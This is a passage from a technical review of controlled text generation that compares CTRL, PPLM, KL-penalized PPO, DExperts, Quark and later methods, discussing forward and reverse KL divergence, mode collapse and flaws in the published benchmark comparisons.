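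Training with control codes fits p(x|c) directly, with no approximation by gradients or rewards, but it fits the distribution of the labeled corpus. Suppose the corpus contains the three continuations in the ratio 1:1:8 under a "positive" code. The model will learn probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, regardless of the probabilities GPT-2 assigns. These match the Bayesian target only if the base model was trained on the same corpus and the label marks only the attribute. Keskar and colleagues used labels that mark a source, so CTRL's target includes the source's subjects and cultural associations.

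PPO has the right target for its reward, but the test with the simulated labeler showed that a run of normal length stops short of it. To estimate the best possible reward in that test, Ziegler and colleagues sampled many continuations from the base model and weighted each by exp(r/β), which requires no training. The estimate works only at modest divergences, because when the target is far from the base model, the sample contains hardly any of the texts that are likely under the target.

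### Two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the direction matters when the policy cannot match its target exactly. The forward divergence, KL(π\*, π), averages over texts drawn from the target. It becomes very large if the target often produces a text that the policy almost never writes. The reverse divergence, KL(π, π\*), averages over texts drawn from the policy. It penalizes the policy for writing texts that are unlikely under the target, but only slightly for omitting texts that the target produces.

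Suppose the target consists almost entirely of happy stories and happy reviews in equal parts. Suppose also that a model is too limited to match this, and can either write almost only stories or write stories, reviews and gibberish equally often.

| | Stories | Reviews | Gibberish | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | | |
| Narrow policy | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
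| Broad policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

The broad policy has the lower forward divergence, even though a third of its output is gibberish. Reverse divergence is lower for the narrow policy, which omits the reviews.

Ordinary training on labeled text minimizes the forward divergence from the data, because the next-token loss is an average over the texts in the corpus. A model with control codes is therefore trained to cover everything under a code, including video labels. Penalized reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse divergence, as derived above, so it tends to settle on part of its target. (The penalty in the reward compares the policy with the base model, not with π\*.) The smiling constables in the sentiment policy's samples are consistent with this tendency, though a small β could produce the same effect.

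### Control as a constraint on the distribution

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, begin with the target and only then choose a way to train. The user states conditions that the model's output must meet, and the target is the distribution that meets them with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. If every text must have some property, the solution is

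p(x) ∝ ρ(x) · b(x)

where b(x) is 1 for texts with the property and 0 for the rest. This is Bayes' rule with a classifier that is always certain. Texts with the property keep their relative probabilities and the others disappear.

A condition can also apply to the output as a whole, such as "half of the biographies should be about women", which no single text can satisfy or violate. The solution then multiplies the probability of each text by exp(λ · φ(x)), where φ(x) is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise, and a program searches for the λ that gives the required share. A GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women 7.4% of the time. To reach 50%, biographies of women need about 12.5 times their original weight, or λ = 2.5. Penalized reinforcement learning with φ as the reward would have the same target at β = 1/λ, or 0.4, so the main novelty is calculating λ from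 the user's requirement.

Training minimizes the forward divergence, which would normally require samples from the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that these samples are unavailable and gives this as the reason most methods use the reverse divergence. Khalifa and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling from a model they have and weighting each text by how much more likely it is under the target than under that model. In the first round that model is GPT-2, so if the condition is strict, the program trains only on the GPT-2 texts that meet it. Later rounds sample from the partly trained policy, which produces such texts more often.

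Khalifa and colleagues compared their method with Ziegler and colleagues' on 17 conditions: nine single words, four of PPLM's word lists and four classes from PPLM's classifiers. Ziegler's method scored slightly higher on the conditions but gave less varied text and trained less steadily. For the "very positive" condition, 4,418 of 10,000 texts from Ziegler's method were the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" and another 3,560 were a single line advertising news coverage. The printed samples from Khalifa and colleagues' method each occurred once.

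Their method often missed its targets. The share of biographies about women rose to about 36%, short of the 50% target. When every biography also had to be about a scientist, 74.7% were about scientists and 28.8% were about women. The formula describes the target distribution exactly, but training a model to sample from it remains difficult.

### The same target under different divergences

The comparison over 17 conditions varied the target as well as the divergence, because Ziegler's method used the condition as a reward and so had a softer target. Go and colleagues kept the target fixed and varied the divergence. In their sentiment test on the smallest GPT-2, the reward was the log-probability from a sentiment classifier, with β = 0.1.

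Training on reverse divergence gave the highest sentiment score and the least varied text. It came closest to the target as measured by reverse divergence but failed to reduce the other divergences tracked. Across all the tests, forward divergence was at the opposite extreme, with high variety and weaker control. Its training was also noisy, since a few texts with huge weights could dominate a batch. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, was usually the best compromise. The ordering stayed the same for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

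When Go and colleagues chose a target that the policy could represent exactly, the policy fitted with the reverse divergence narrowed early in training and then recovered. This result supports the theory that minimizing any divergence leads to the same distribution if the policy can represent the target.

Some of the narrowness comes from the target itself. At β = 0.1, the Bayesian formula gave one continuation 99% of the probability before any training began. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make this case in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, finding that a weak KL penalty in either direction tends to define a concentrated target. Giving two texts the same reward doesn't make them equally likely, because they keep the ratio they had under the base model.

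*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula, arguing that the penalty rules out collapse because π\* gives some probability to everything the base model can write. This guarantee is weak, since in the example with β = 0.1, the first continuation keeps a probability of about two in a billion.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when a model cannot reach its target, any advantage in the share of acceptable outputs eventually outweighs closeness to the base model as β shrinks, so training drifts toward policies that repeat a few safe answers. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

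A stronger penalty does not always preserve variety. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model at several penalty strengths β. On a planning task where the initial model's solutions were already varied, β = 0.3 kept them varied. The diversity score went from 0.91 to 0.93, and the model found a correct answer within eight attempts on 82.5% of problems. On a mathematical task, the same β left little variety and a success rate of only 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that rehearsed earlier correct solutions.

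### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) use the shared target to reinterpret preference fine-tuning. They start with reinforcement learning without a penalty, where the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. This would happen even if the reward captured human taste perfectly and the search missed nothing. They therefore argue that the goal itself is wrong for a language model, which should produce a range of texts.

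They interpret the penalized problem as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior, the reward as the evidence and π\* as the posterior. To derive this, they take a reward that is never above zero and treat exp(r) as the probability that a text is acceptable. The penalized objective with β = 1 is then a lower bound on the log-probability of acceptable text. Maximizing such a bound is the standard technique of variational inference, which approximates a posterior with a simpler distribution. PPLM belongs to the other main family of inference techniques, which sample from the posterior without training a new model.

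This view helps developers distinguish between defining the wrong target and approximating the right one badly. In the run with the sign error, the optimization worked well but the target was wrong. PPLM's "war war for war" is harder to classify because the word list is a poor attribute model and the sampling is also crude.

Korbak and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework. They argue that reward maximization degenerates without a divergence from a target, while Khalifa and colleagues' method works well by minimizing a divergence and is not reinforcement learning, so the divergence should get the credit. This argument is persuasive on why the text stays readable. It is less informative on whether the text has the right attribute, because the reward still determines the target, and any reward can serve as "evidence" once exponentiated.

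The theory offers little help in choosing settings such as β. It also does not yet explain why reward grows roughly in line with the square root of the divergence during training, as Bai and colleagues reported in 2022.

The penalty may also matter less in practice than in the derivation. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance. The penalty can increase the learned reward at the same divergence, but without increasing the true reward that the learned reward approximates.

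## The 2019 comparison of all three methods

PPLM was the last of the three methods to appear, so Dathathri and colleagues, who developed it, could test it against the other two. They ran the released CTRL model and a released version of the preference-tuned GPT-2 on the same openings as PPLM. They also included weighted decoding, which they considered a weak baseline. PPLM performed about as well as CTRL and much better than the preference-tuned model. But the comparison with CTRL used few texts. The preference-tuned model was probably much smaller than the one behind Ziegler and colleagues' main results, and it had not been trained for the task.

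### How the test worked

For sentiment, the team used 15 openings, including "The chicken", "The road" and "The year is 1910." For topics, they picked 20 at random from a library's guide to starting sentences, including "In summary", "Views on" and "It has been shown".

The comparison used three texts per opening from both PPLM and weighted decoding for every topic and sentiment. It used only one per opening from CTRL, because CTRL's near-greedy sampling leaves almost no variation between attempts. It used three per opening from the preference-tuned model, but only for positive sentiment, because that model could not write negative text on request.

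The team paired each text from another method with a PPLM text that had the same target. Three annotators from a group of nine professionals then judged each pair blind, with "both" and "neither" as possible answers, and the majority vote decided the result. They also rated the fluency of each text separately. No annotator compared CTRL with the preference-tuned model directly.

CTRL needed a control code for each attribute. The team found codes for both sentiments and for five of the seven topics, but none for military affairs or space. For topics they added the secondary code "Text:", which CTRL's developers had suggested for longer and more fluent passages. Bryan McCann, one of those developers, provided samples for the comparison, so a poor choice of settings is less likely to explain CTRL's results. For each attribute, the table gives the code and the number of CTRL texts that had the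 attribute, which is calculated from the published percentages.

| Attribute | CTRL code | Texts with the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Christianity Text: | 20 of 20 |
| Politics | Politics Text: | 10 of 20 |
| Science | Science Text: | 8 of 20 |
| Computers | Technologies Text: | 7 of 20 |
| Legal | Legal Text: | 5 of 20 |
| Military | no match | – |
| Space | no match | – |
| Positive sentiment | Reviews Rating: 5.0 | 12 of 15 |
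| Negative sentiment | Reviews Rating: 1.0 | 11 of 15 |

### The paired results

Each row of the next table is a separate comparison between PPLM and one other method. Each percentage is the share of texts that annotators judged to have the attribute, and the average fluency rating follows in brackets.

| Other method and task | Texts from each | Other method | PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL, sentiment | 30 | 76.7% (3.54) | 70.0% (3.36) |
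| Preference-tuned GPT-2, positive only | 45 | 13.3% (3.31) | 84.4% (3.68) |
| Weighted decoding, sentiment | 90 | 18.9% (3.67) | 61.1% (3.75) |
| CTRL, topic | 100 | 50.0% (3.63) | 56.0% (3.61) |
| Weighted decoding, topic | 420 | 35.7% (3.48) | 47.8% (3.87) |

The two scores in each row can add up to more or less than 100%, because annotators could credit both texts or neither. CTRL's and PPLM's sentiment scores add up to 146.7%, so annotators must have credited both texts in at least 14 of the 30 pairs.

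The team computed perplexity with the original GPT, and it differed more between the methods than the fluency ratings did. On sentiment, it was 37.4 for CTRL, 46.6 for PPLM, 31.7 for weighted decoding and 217.3 for the preference-tuned model. CTRL's low perplexity is partly expected, because its sampling was near-greedy.

Annotators rated the preference-tuned model's text 3.31 out of 5 for fluency, close to PPLM's 3.36 in the comparison with CTRL, even though its perplexity of 217.3 suggests almost unreadable text. The perplexities also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 176. On sentiment, the model had the highest share of distinct words, at 0.54, while no other method exceeded 0.37. The high perplexity and the high share of distinct words would both be consistent with short texts, which give the scoring model less context for its predictions and leave fewer chances for a word to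 recur.

### Too few texts to separate CTRL and PPLM

CTRL led PPLM on sentiment by 23 texts to 21, out of 30 each. If we treat the texts as independent, chance would typically shift the gap between two such scores by about 11 percentage points, more than the observed gap of 7. The data are consistent with anything from a CTRL lead of about 29 points to a PPLM lead of about 16.

The topic scores, 50 texts against 56 out of 100, are no more decisive, because chance would typically shift that 6-point gap by about 7 points. Dathathri and colleagues describe PPLM as "on par" with the baselines and often better. For CTRL, it would be more accurate to say that the test did not show which was better, since a sample this small could easily miss a large difference.

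CTRL's results also varied widely by topic, which the average doesn't show. All 20 of its religion texts were on topic, compared with 30 of the 80 texts (37.5%) for the other four topics. In the separate comparison of its own variants, PPLM averaged 59.0% on those four topics and 54.2% on religion. The near tie therefore probably combines a large CTRL lead on religion with PPLM leads on the other topics, though the scores come from different pairings.

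The choice of codes may explain some of this unevenness. Nearly everything in a forum about Christianity concerns religion, while "Technologies" covers much more than computers. A post under the Legal code may describe a quarrel with a landlord at length before mentioning the law, so it might not look especially legal beside a PPLM text full of courts and judges.

PPLM's lead over weighted decoding is better supported. Annotators judged that 55 of 90 PPLM texts had the intended sentiment, compared with 17 of 90 from weighted decoding, a gap far larger than chance would produce. On topics, the 12-point gap is more than three times the typical chance variation. This calculation somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because the 420 texts share only 20 openings and so are not fully independent.

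Weighted decoding still did well on some topics. Annotators judged 63.3% of its legal texts to be on topic, the highest score of any method for that subject, but only 10% of its texts about space. Raising the probability of listed words seems to be enough when those words fit easily into ordinary prose, but it does little when GPT-2 gives them almost no probability to begin with.

### Mismatched and inconsistent figures

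The discussion in the PPLM paper doesn't always use the paired scores. For topic control, it compares PPLM's 51.7% with CTRL's 50.0%, but PPLM's figure comes from a comparison of PPLM variants and covers seven topics, while CTRL's covers five. The two extra topics, military affairs and space, were among PPLM's weaker ones and lowered its average. On the five topics that CTRL could attempt, PPLM averaged 58.1% in the comparison of variants.

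The sentiment scores compared in the discussion are 73.7% for PPLM and 80.0% for CTRL. PPLM's score is an average over positive and negative texts, but CTRL's covers only positive texts. The paired scores are 70.0% for PPLM and 76.7% for CTRL, which leaves nearly the same gap.

A more serious inconsistency affects the preference-tuned model. The main results give it 13.3% on positive sentiment, or 6 of 45 texts, while the appendix gives 26.7%, or 12 of 45. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The main results average the other methods over two sentiments, so the lower figure may be the average of 26.7% and a zero for negative sentiment, which was never attempted with this model. Its fluency rating also differs between the two, at 3.31 and 3.16.

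PPLM wins by a wide margin, with 38 texts of 45, whether the tuned model scored 13.3% or 26.7%. The correct figure matters more for judging whether preference fine-tuning had any effect on these openings. Annotators judged 3.7% of unsteered GPT-2's texts positive when positive text was wanted, so the tuned model did somewhat better than no steering if it scored 13.3% and much better if it scored 26.7%. This comparison is loose because the unsteered score comes from other pairings and probably a larger GPT-2.

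### Scores that change with the opponent

PPLM's sentiment score was 61.1% when compared with weighted decoding, 70.0% with CTRL and 84.4% with the preference-tuned model. The team took the PPLM texts for all three comparisons from its comparison of PPLM's variants, where the score was 73.7%. An absolute measure of accuracy should not vary this much when the texts come from the same set.

When people judge texts in pairs, a method's score can vary with its opponent, since a mildly cheerful passage may seem positive beside a flat one but not beside a very cheerful one. But this effect should raise PPLM's score against any weak opponent, and PPLM scored lowest against weighted decoding, which was weak. The positive-only task doesn't explain the 84.4% either, since PPLM did about equally well on positive and negative texts in the comparison of its variants (74.8% and 72.6%). The gap between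 61.1% and 84.4% is also about three times what chance would typically produce with samples of this size, so its cause remains unclear.

PPLM's fluency ratings also rose, from 3.29 in the comparison of variants to 3.75 in the comparison with weighted decoding, even though annotators rated each text separately. They may have judged each text against the others they read in the same session.

Comparing numbers from different rows is therefore unsafe. The gap between CTRL's 76.7% and the preference-tuned model's 13.3% does not measure the difference between the two methods, because annotators judged each against different PPLM texts and one score covers only positive sentiment.

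### Ten attempts against one

The team reranked only PPLM's texts, which gave it an advantage over the other methods. They selected its 90 sentiment texts from about 900 attempts and used the other methods' outputs without any selection.

This advantage was large on sentiment, where reranking had raised PPLM's score from 39.6% to 73.7%. Without reranking, PPLM would probably have lost clearly to CTRL. It would probably still have beaten weighted decoding, because even its unranked texts scored higher on both topics and sentiment, though these scores again came from different pairings.

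The preference-tuned model could have scored much higher with the same treatment. If each of its texts had a 13.3% chance of being positive, 76% of batches of ten would contain at least one positive text. If the chance were 26.7%, about 96% would. These are upper limits, because they assume that a classifier always finds the positive text and that every opening is equally easy. Even so, much of the gap between 13.3% and 84.4% could come from the number of attempts.

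CTRL would have been harder to rerank, because the testers would have had to raise the temperature to get varied texts, which might have made the texts worse. But CTRL had the advantage of being nearly five times as large as the GPT-2 model that PPLM steered. That advantage works against the one PPLM got from reranking, and their net effect can't be estimated from the test.

### A classifier and people disagree

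Dathathri and colleagues also scored the sentiment texts with a separate classifier trained on IMDb film reviews. It labeled 77.8% of the preference-tuned model's texts positive, or 35 of 45, although annotators had judged only 6 to be positive. PPLM's share was almost the same, at 78.8%.

One likely cause is how the classifier handled neutral texts, since it had no "neither" label. If it tended to label them positive, that would have helped the preference-tuned model, which was tested only on positive sentiment. Suppose the classifier labels 70% of neutral texts positive. A method that always writes neutral text will score 70% when the target is positive and 30% when it is negative, for an average of 50%. The other methods were tested on both sentiments, so any such bias would largely cancel out in their averages.

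The same classifier's score of 52.2% for unsteered GPT-2 is therefore no evidence that the classifier was balanced, because a strong bias in either direction would also produce an average near 50%. Its score for unsteered texts on the positive target alone would have shown whether it was balanced.

The annotators may have erred in the other direction. They chose between two texts, and PPLM's positive style was emphatic. One sample calls a chicken "wonderfully moist, perfectly delicious, superbly fresh", and a pleasant but restrained passage could look neutral beside that. The preference-tuned model's true share of positive texts is probably between the annotators' figure and the classifier's, but the test doesn't show where.

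The classifier also scored CTRL higher than the annotators did, at 96.6% compared with 76.7%. CTRL generated these texts with its Reviews codes, so they resembled the reviews the classifier was trained on.

### The preference-tuned model out of its element

Ziegler and colleagues had trained their sentiment policy on fiction excerpts of at least 32 tokens. Each excerpt ended with a period, so the policy always began a new sentence in a scene that was already established. In the PPLM test, 11 of the 15 openings had two words, and only "The year is 1910." was a complete sentence. For the other 14, the policy had to finish a sentence, such as one about a potato or a road, with little context to indicate the kind of text.

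The preference-tuned model had also learned to write only 24 tokens, and its reward model scored nothing beyond that point. The samples printed in the PPLM paper run to several sentences. If the testers asked the preference-tuned model for passages of similar length, most of each passage fell beyond the 24 tokens that its training had rewarded.

The standard for positive text also differed. The policy often made a character smile, but an opening such as "The lake" has no characters. The KL penalty had kept the policy close to a version of GPT-2 trained on books, so training did little to push it toward the enthusiastic tone of a review, which PPLM's film-review classifier encouraged.

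The preference-tuned GPT-2 in the comparison was probably smaller than the 345 million parameters listed in the PPLM paper, which is also the size of the model that PPLM steered. Ziegler and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter model for their main results, but they state that their public code works only with the 124-million-parameter version, and they released fine-tuned copies of that version. In the code's public repository, OpenAI's *lm-human-preferences*, the developers also report testing only the 124-million-parameter version, and they provide trained policies that anyone can sample from.

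Dathathri and colleagues cite this repository as their source, so they most likely tested a 124-million-parameter policy. This is an inference, because the size they list matches neither the model in the main experiments nor the released model. If the inference is right, the policy they tested was about a third the size of PPLM's GPT-2 and a sixth the size of the policy that people preferred to its base model 88% of the time on the task it was fine-tuned for.

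The human labels in the release came from runs of the larger model. If the small policy's reward model was trained on those labels, its training data consisted of judgments of text that the small policy had not generated.

The test is still useful for judging the released model, since someone who downloaded it in 2019 and gave it two-word openings would have seen few clearly positive texts. But the test doesn't show how well preference fine-tuning works when the training covers the kind of text the user wants.

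### No shared test of style

Positive sentiment was the only attribute for which all three methods produced text. Only CTRL and PPLM produced text for topics. The 2019 results cannot be used to rank the three methods on style, because Dathathri and colleagues tested only PPLM's variants on clickbait, and Ziegler and colleagues compared their descriptiveness policies only with one another and with the base model.

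### What a fair test would have needed

A fair test would have started from one base model. PPLM can steer any transformer, so the testers could have run it on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to compare it with the released policy. A matching version of CTRL would have taken more work, because it would have required training a model of that size on text with control codes.

The comparison should have included openings that suited each method, such as paragraphs of fiction as well as two-word phrases, and kept all continuations the same length. The results for each kind of opening would then have shown how well each method's control carried over to unfamiliar text.

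The comparison should also have given every method the same number of attempts, ranked them with one shared classifier, and reported results with and without ranking. Steering strength affects how fair the comparison is too. The PPLM team used a weaker mixing exponent for religion (0.8) than for the other topics (0.9), which suggests some adjustment by topic, while the preference-tuned model had its strength fixed in its weights. Testing each method at several settings would have shown how much control it offered at a given level of fluency.

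Annotators could have rated each text alone as positive, negative or neutral. Those ratings would have been comparable across all the methods and would have kept neutral texts separate. Annotators could also have compared CTRL texts directly with preference-tuned texts, a pairing missing from the design.

The comparison with CTRL also used too few texts to reliably detect a true difference as small as the one between 70.0% and 76.7%. It had 30 from each method and would have needed about 700, ideally from hundreds of openings.

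Descriptiveness would have been a practical style for testing all three methods. Ziegler and colleagues had already defined it for labelers and trained a policy for it. The labelers' choices could also have trained a classifier for PPLM, and that classifier could have labeled text for a new control code.

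## Later comparisons on shared prompts and classifiers

The 2019 comparison tested sentiment on only 15 openings. Later teams used thousands of shared prompts and scored the output with classifiers. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) built a sentiment test that included CTRL, PPLM and GeDi. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) added a policy trained with PPO in *Quark*, and Lorandi and Belz (2026) reused the neutral prompts to compare 12 systems. Most of the systems in these tests build on GPT-2, and none is newer than 2023.

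### Neutral and opposing prompts

Liu and colleagues took the first halves of sentences from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and kept those that were 4 to 10 tokens long as prompts. GPT-2 Large continued each of 100,000 such prompts 25 times, and a classifier labeled every continuation positive or negative.

These labels determined three sets of prompts. The 5,000 neutral prompts, such as "Trust in automation can only evolve from", had 12 or 13 positive continuations out of the 25 that GPT-2 generated. The 2,500 negative prompts had none, and the 2,500 positive prompts had 24 or 25. Steering against the prompt is much harder than steering from a neutral one. Reranking alone would fail on the negative prompts, because none of the 25 continuations were positive.

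In the test, each method generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt, and the classifier counted those with the wanted sentiment. The team ran PPLM on only a tenth of the prompts because it was so slow.

### How DExperts steers

DExperts, the team's own method, uses two fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 to steer a third. The "expert" learns from positive film reviews and the "anti-expert" from negative ones, with fewer than 5,000 reviews each. At every step, the program adds the difference between their token scores to the base model's scores:

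s = s₀ + α · (s⁺ − s⁻)

This multiplies each token's probability under the base model by (p⁺/p⁻)^α, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the base model gives "good" and "dull" a probability of 0.5 each, the expert gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and the anti-expert gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The probability of "good" rises to 0.78 at α = 1 and to 0.98 at α = 3.2, the value used in the sentiment test. Negative values of α steer toward negative text, and α = 0 leaves the base model unchanged.

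### Results on the shared sentiment test

The table gives the percentage of continuations that the classifier judged to have the intended sentiment. Both papers report only the share of positive text, so the figures in the last two columns are 100 minus that share.

| Method | Positive, neutral prompts | Positive, negative prompts | Negative, neutral prompts | Negative, positive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
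| GPT-2, unsteered | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.9 |
| PPLM | 52.7 | 8.7 | 61.0 | 10.3 |
| CTRL | 61.8 | 18.9 | 62.4 | 21.0 |
| GeDi | 86.0 | 26.8 | 91.3 | 60.4 |
| DExperts | 94.5 | 36.4 | 96.2 | 64.0 |
| PPO | 94.1 | 43.1 | 96.4 | 67.8 |
| Quark | 95.0 | 46.6 | 97.3 | 72.5 |

The best three methods perform about equally on neutral prompts but differ more clearly when the prompt's sentiment is the opposite of the target. No method turned a negative prompt positive even half the time. Every method did better at turning positive prompts negative, which Liu and colleagues suggest is a simpler task.

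Human annotators also compared DExperts with the earlier methods. When the task was to turn positive prompts negative, they chose text from DExperts over text from CTRL, PPLM and two other models 62% to 78% of the time. GeDi came close to DExperts on sentiment in this task, but its text was less fluent and less relevant to the prompt.

### Why CTRL and PPLM scored low

CTRL's training data is a plausible cause of its result. The testers used the rating codes from Amazon reviews, but the prompts came from general web text. A product review could begin with "The chicken", an opening from the 2019 test, but probably not with half a sentence about trust in automation. Liu and colleagues conclude that CTRL behaves like an ordinary language model on such prompts, with good fluency and little control.

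When the positive expert from DExperts generated text without the base model, 43.8% of its continuations of negative prompts were positive, a higher share than with DExperts itself. But it tended to steer every text toward films, and its perplexity was higher.

PPLM's score is harder to interpret. The team chose its step size on 20 prompts from a separate toxicity test and lacked the resources to repeat the search for sentiment. Its value of 0.20 was almost seven times the 0.03 that Dathathri and colleagues had used for sentiment, with the same ten updates per token. Such large steps could explain PPLM's perplexity of 142 for positive text, which the team traced to occasional outputs of extremely low probability. They don't explain the weak control, since larger steps should normally strengthen it.

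The lack of reranking is a more likely cause. Reranking nearly doubled PPLM's sentiment score in the 2019 tests, but the settings in the DExperts paper do not include it.

### A classifier as PPO's reward

The PPO policy in this test is only partly comparable to Ziegler and colleagues' model, because its reward came from a sentiment classifier rather than a reward model trained on human choices between texts. The result is evidence of how well PPO can optimize a given score, but it doesn't show how well PPO would have done with a reward model trained that way.

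PPO also had two advantages over the decoding methods. Its reward appears to have come from the same classifier that scored the test outputs, and it was trained on 85,000 prompts from the same collection as the test prompts. The preference-tuned model in the 2019 comparison, by contrast, was tested on openings unlike those in its training.

Quark had the same advantages. It combines a reward with control codes. It sorts the model's own samples into five groups by reward, trains the model with a different token in front of each group's samples, and generates new text with the token for the highest-reward group.

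Human judgments make it less likely that Quark merely learned the classifier's quirks. For positive text, annotators preferred Quark to DExperts in 32% of pairs and DExperts in 18%, with no preference in the rest. When they compared Quark with PPO, they preferred Quark in 16% of pairs and PPO in 6%. Lu and colleagues did not have people compare PPO directly with CTRL, PPLM or GeDi, so the evidence for PPO's lead over those methods comes from the classifier.

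PPO's advantage in fluency is smaller than it looks. The Quark paper reports a perplexity of 15.2 for PPO in positive steering, compared with 43.8 for CTRL and 58.4 for GeDi. But it took the figures for the earlier methods from the DExperts paper, and the two papers probably calculated perplexity differently, since unsteered GPT-2 has a perplexity of 11.4 in the Quark paper and 29.3 in the DExperts paper.

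A safer comparison divides each method's perplexity by the figure for GPT-2 in the paper that measured it. PPO's is then 1.3 times GPT-2's, CTRL's 1.5 times, DExperts' 1.6 times and GeDi's twice. PPO still comes out ahead, but the gap is much narrower. (The Quark paper also gives DExperts a perplexity of 25.83 where the original has 45.83, which looks like a copying error.)

### The design of the 2026 comparison

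Lorandi and Belz wanted to compare systems whose developers had used different prompts and classifiers. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of language research, in September 2023 and found 110 papers that proposed a control method. They kept systems with public code and trained models for the three most common kinds of control: sentiment, topic and keywords. They added two important systems from outside the archive and two chat models steered by prompts, Falcon 40B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat.

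The test used four sets of prompts: 35 from the PPLM paper, the 5,000 neutral prompts, 1,571 from a story-completion test, and 625 image captions and similar sentences. Each system generated one text per prompt for each attribute value with each of three random seeds, or about 43,000 texts per system for sentiment. The overall scores weight each set by its size, so the neutral prompts account for 69% of a sentiment score and the PPLM prompts for less than 1%.

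Three classifiers scored each text, and the main score is the average of the three. The sentiment test also included three methods newer than those already described. Prior CTG and DisCup train vectors that are placed before the text to guide GPT-2 toward the attribute. BOLT adds a bias to each token's score and adjusts these biases for every text.

The study did not test style or use human judges, and its authors acknowledge both limits. It also did not include an unsteered model or any system tuned on people's preferences about sentiment. Llama 2 Chat was fine-tuned on preferences, but for general helpfulness and safety, and the testers used a prompt to ask it for a sentiment.

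### Sentiment under three judges

The table gives the percentage of texts that each classifier labeled with the requested sentiment. "Zero-shot" prompts contained only an instruction, and "few-shot" prompts also contained two examples.

| System | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| DisCup | 92.9 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 91.5 |
| GeDi | 95.0 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 91.2 |
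| Llama 2, zero-shot | 90.6 | 92.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2, few-shot | 82.4 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 82.1 |
| Falcon, zero-shot | 79.8 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| PPLM | 74.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| Falcon, few-shot | 66.3 | 67.2 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| BOLT | 65.0 | 62.6 | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| CAT-PAW | 61.2 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 61.1 |
| DExperts | 50.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

Prior CTG ranks first on average only because of DeBERTa. GeDi leads with each of the other two classifiers, and it leads 97.4% to 92.4% when all three label each text by majority vote.

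DeBERTa is probably the less reliable judge here. When Lorandi and Belz tested the classifiers on labeled Yelp reviews, DeBERTa's precision was 98% but its recall was only 73%, which suggests it misses many positive texts. GeDi's scores fit this explanation, because they were almost perfect for negative text and lower for positive text. Both DeBERTa judges in the study, for sentiment and for topic, also come from the research group that developed Prior CTG. That doesn't prove bias, but it is another reason not to give much weight to a lead of one or two points.

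The larger gaps are more dependable, since GeDi, Prior CTG, DisCup and zero-shot Llama 2 scored well above PPLM on all three classifiers. Llama 2 beat PPLM, BOLT and CAT-PAW by at least 17 points on sentiment, which does not fit well with the study's conclusion that specialized systems consistently beat general chat models. Both chat models date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

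PPLM scored 74.8% in the 2026 test, much higher than its 2021 average of 56.8% over the two sentiments on neutral prompts. Both tests appear to have used the same classifier. One difference is that the 2026 testers put the name of the attribute and a colon before each opening, which gives GPT-2 a hint that the original method does not. The texts could also run to 50 tokens instead of 20, leaving more room for sentiment to show.

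CTRL is missing from this test, even though its rating codes would have allowed it to take part.

### DExperts at chance

DExperts' score of 50.4% is the strangest result. On the neutral prompts alone it scored 50.5%, compared with 95.4% in the original work. All three classifiers gave nearly the same score, so a poor choice of classifier cannot explain the difference.

An unsteered model would score 50%, even with a biased classifier, because any bias cancels out over the two targets.

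A likely explanation is in the appendix, which lists α = 0.0 among DExperts' settings. At that value, the expert and anti-expert have no effect. Using one value of α for both targets would also produce an average near 50%, at any strength, because DExperts needs a positive α for one sentiment and a negative α for the other. Lorandi and Belz do not discuss either possibility.

This explanation is an inference, and the appendix may not record every setting correctly. For PPLM, it lists three updates per token for sentiment and ten for topic, the reverse of the original settings. But sentiment texts took about three times as long to generate as topic texts, which suggests that the appendix swapped the two numbers. The α listed for DExperts could be a similar error. Even so, DExperts scored at chance on prompts where it had previously reached 95%, which is much more likely to reflect a fault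 in the setup than a weakness of the method.

### Topic scores from different topics

The topic classifiers choose among four labels for news articles: World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology. Several systems could not attempt all four.

| System | Topics tested | DistilBERT | BERT | DeBERTa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | All four | 87.0 | 85.6 | 80.2 | 84.3 |
| GeDi | All four | 85.8 | 85.4 | 80.7 | 84.0 |
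| PPLM | Science/Technology | 68.6 | 65.9 | 81.9 | 72.1 |
| CAT-PAW | Science/Technology | 58.3 | 55.2 | 72.6 | 62.0 |
| Llama 2, zero-shot | All four | 59.2 | 59.9 | 47.6 | 55.6 |
| Falcon, zero-shot | All four | 50.3 | 48.5 | 38.8 | 45.9 |
| CTRL | All but World | 42.2 | 38.9 | 40.6 | 40.6 |

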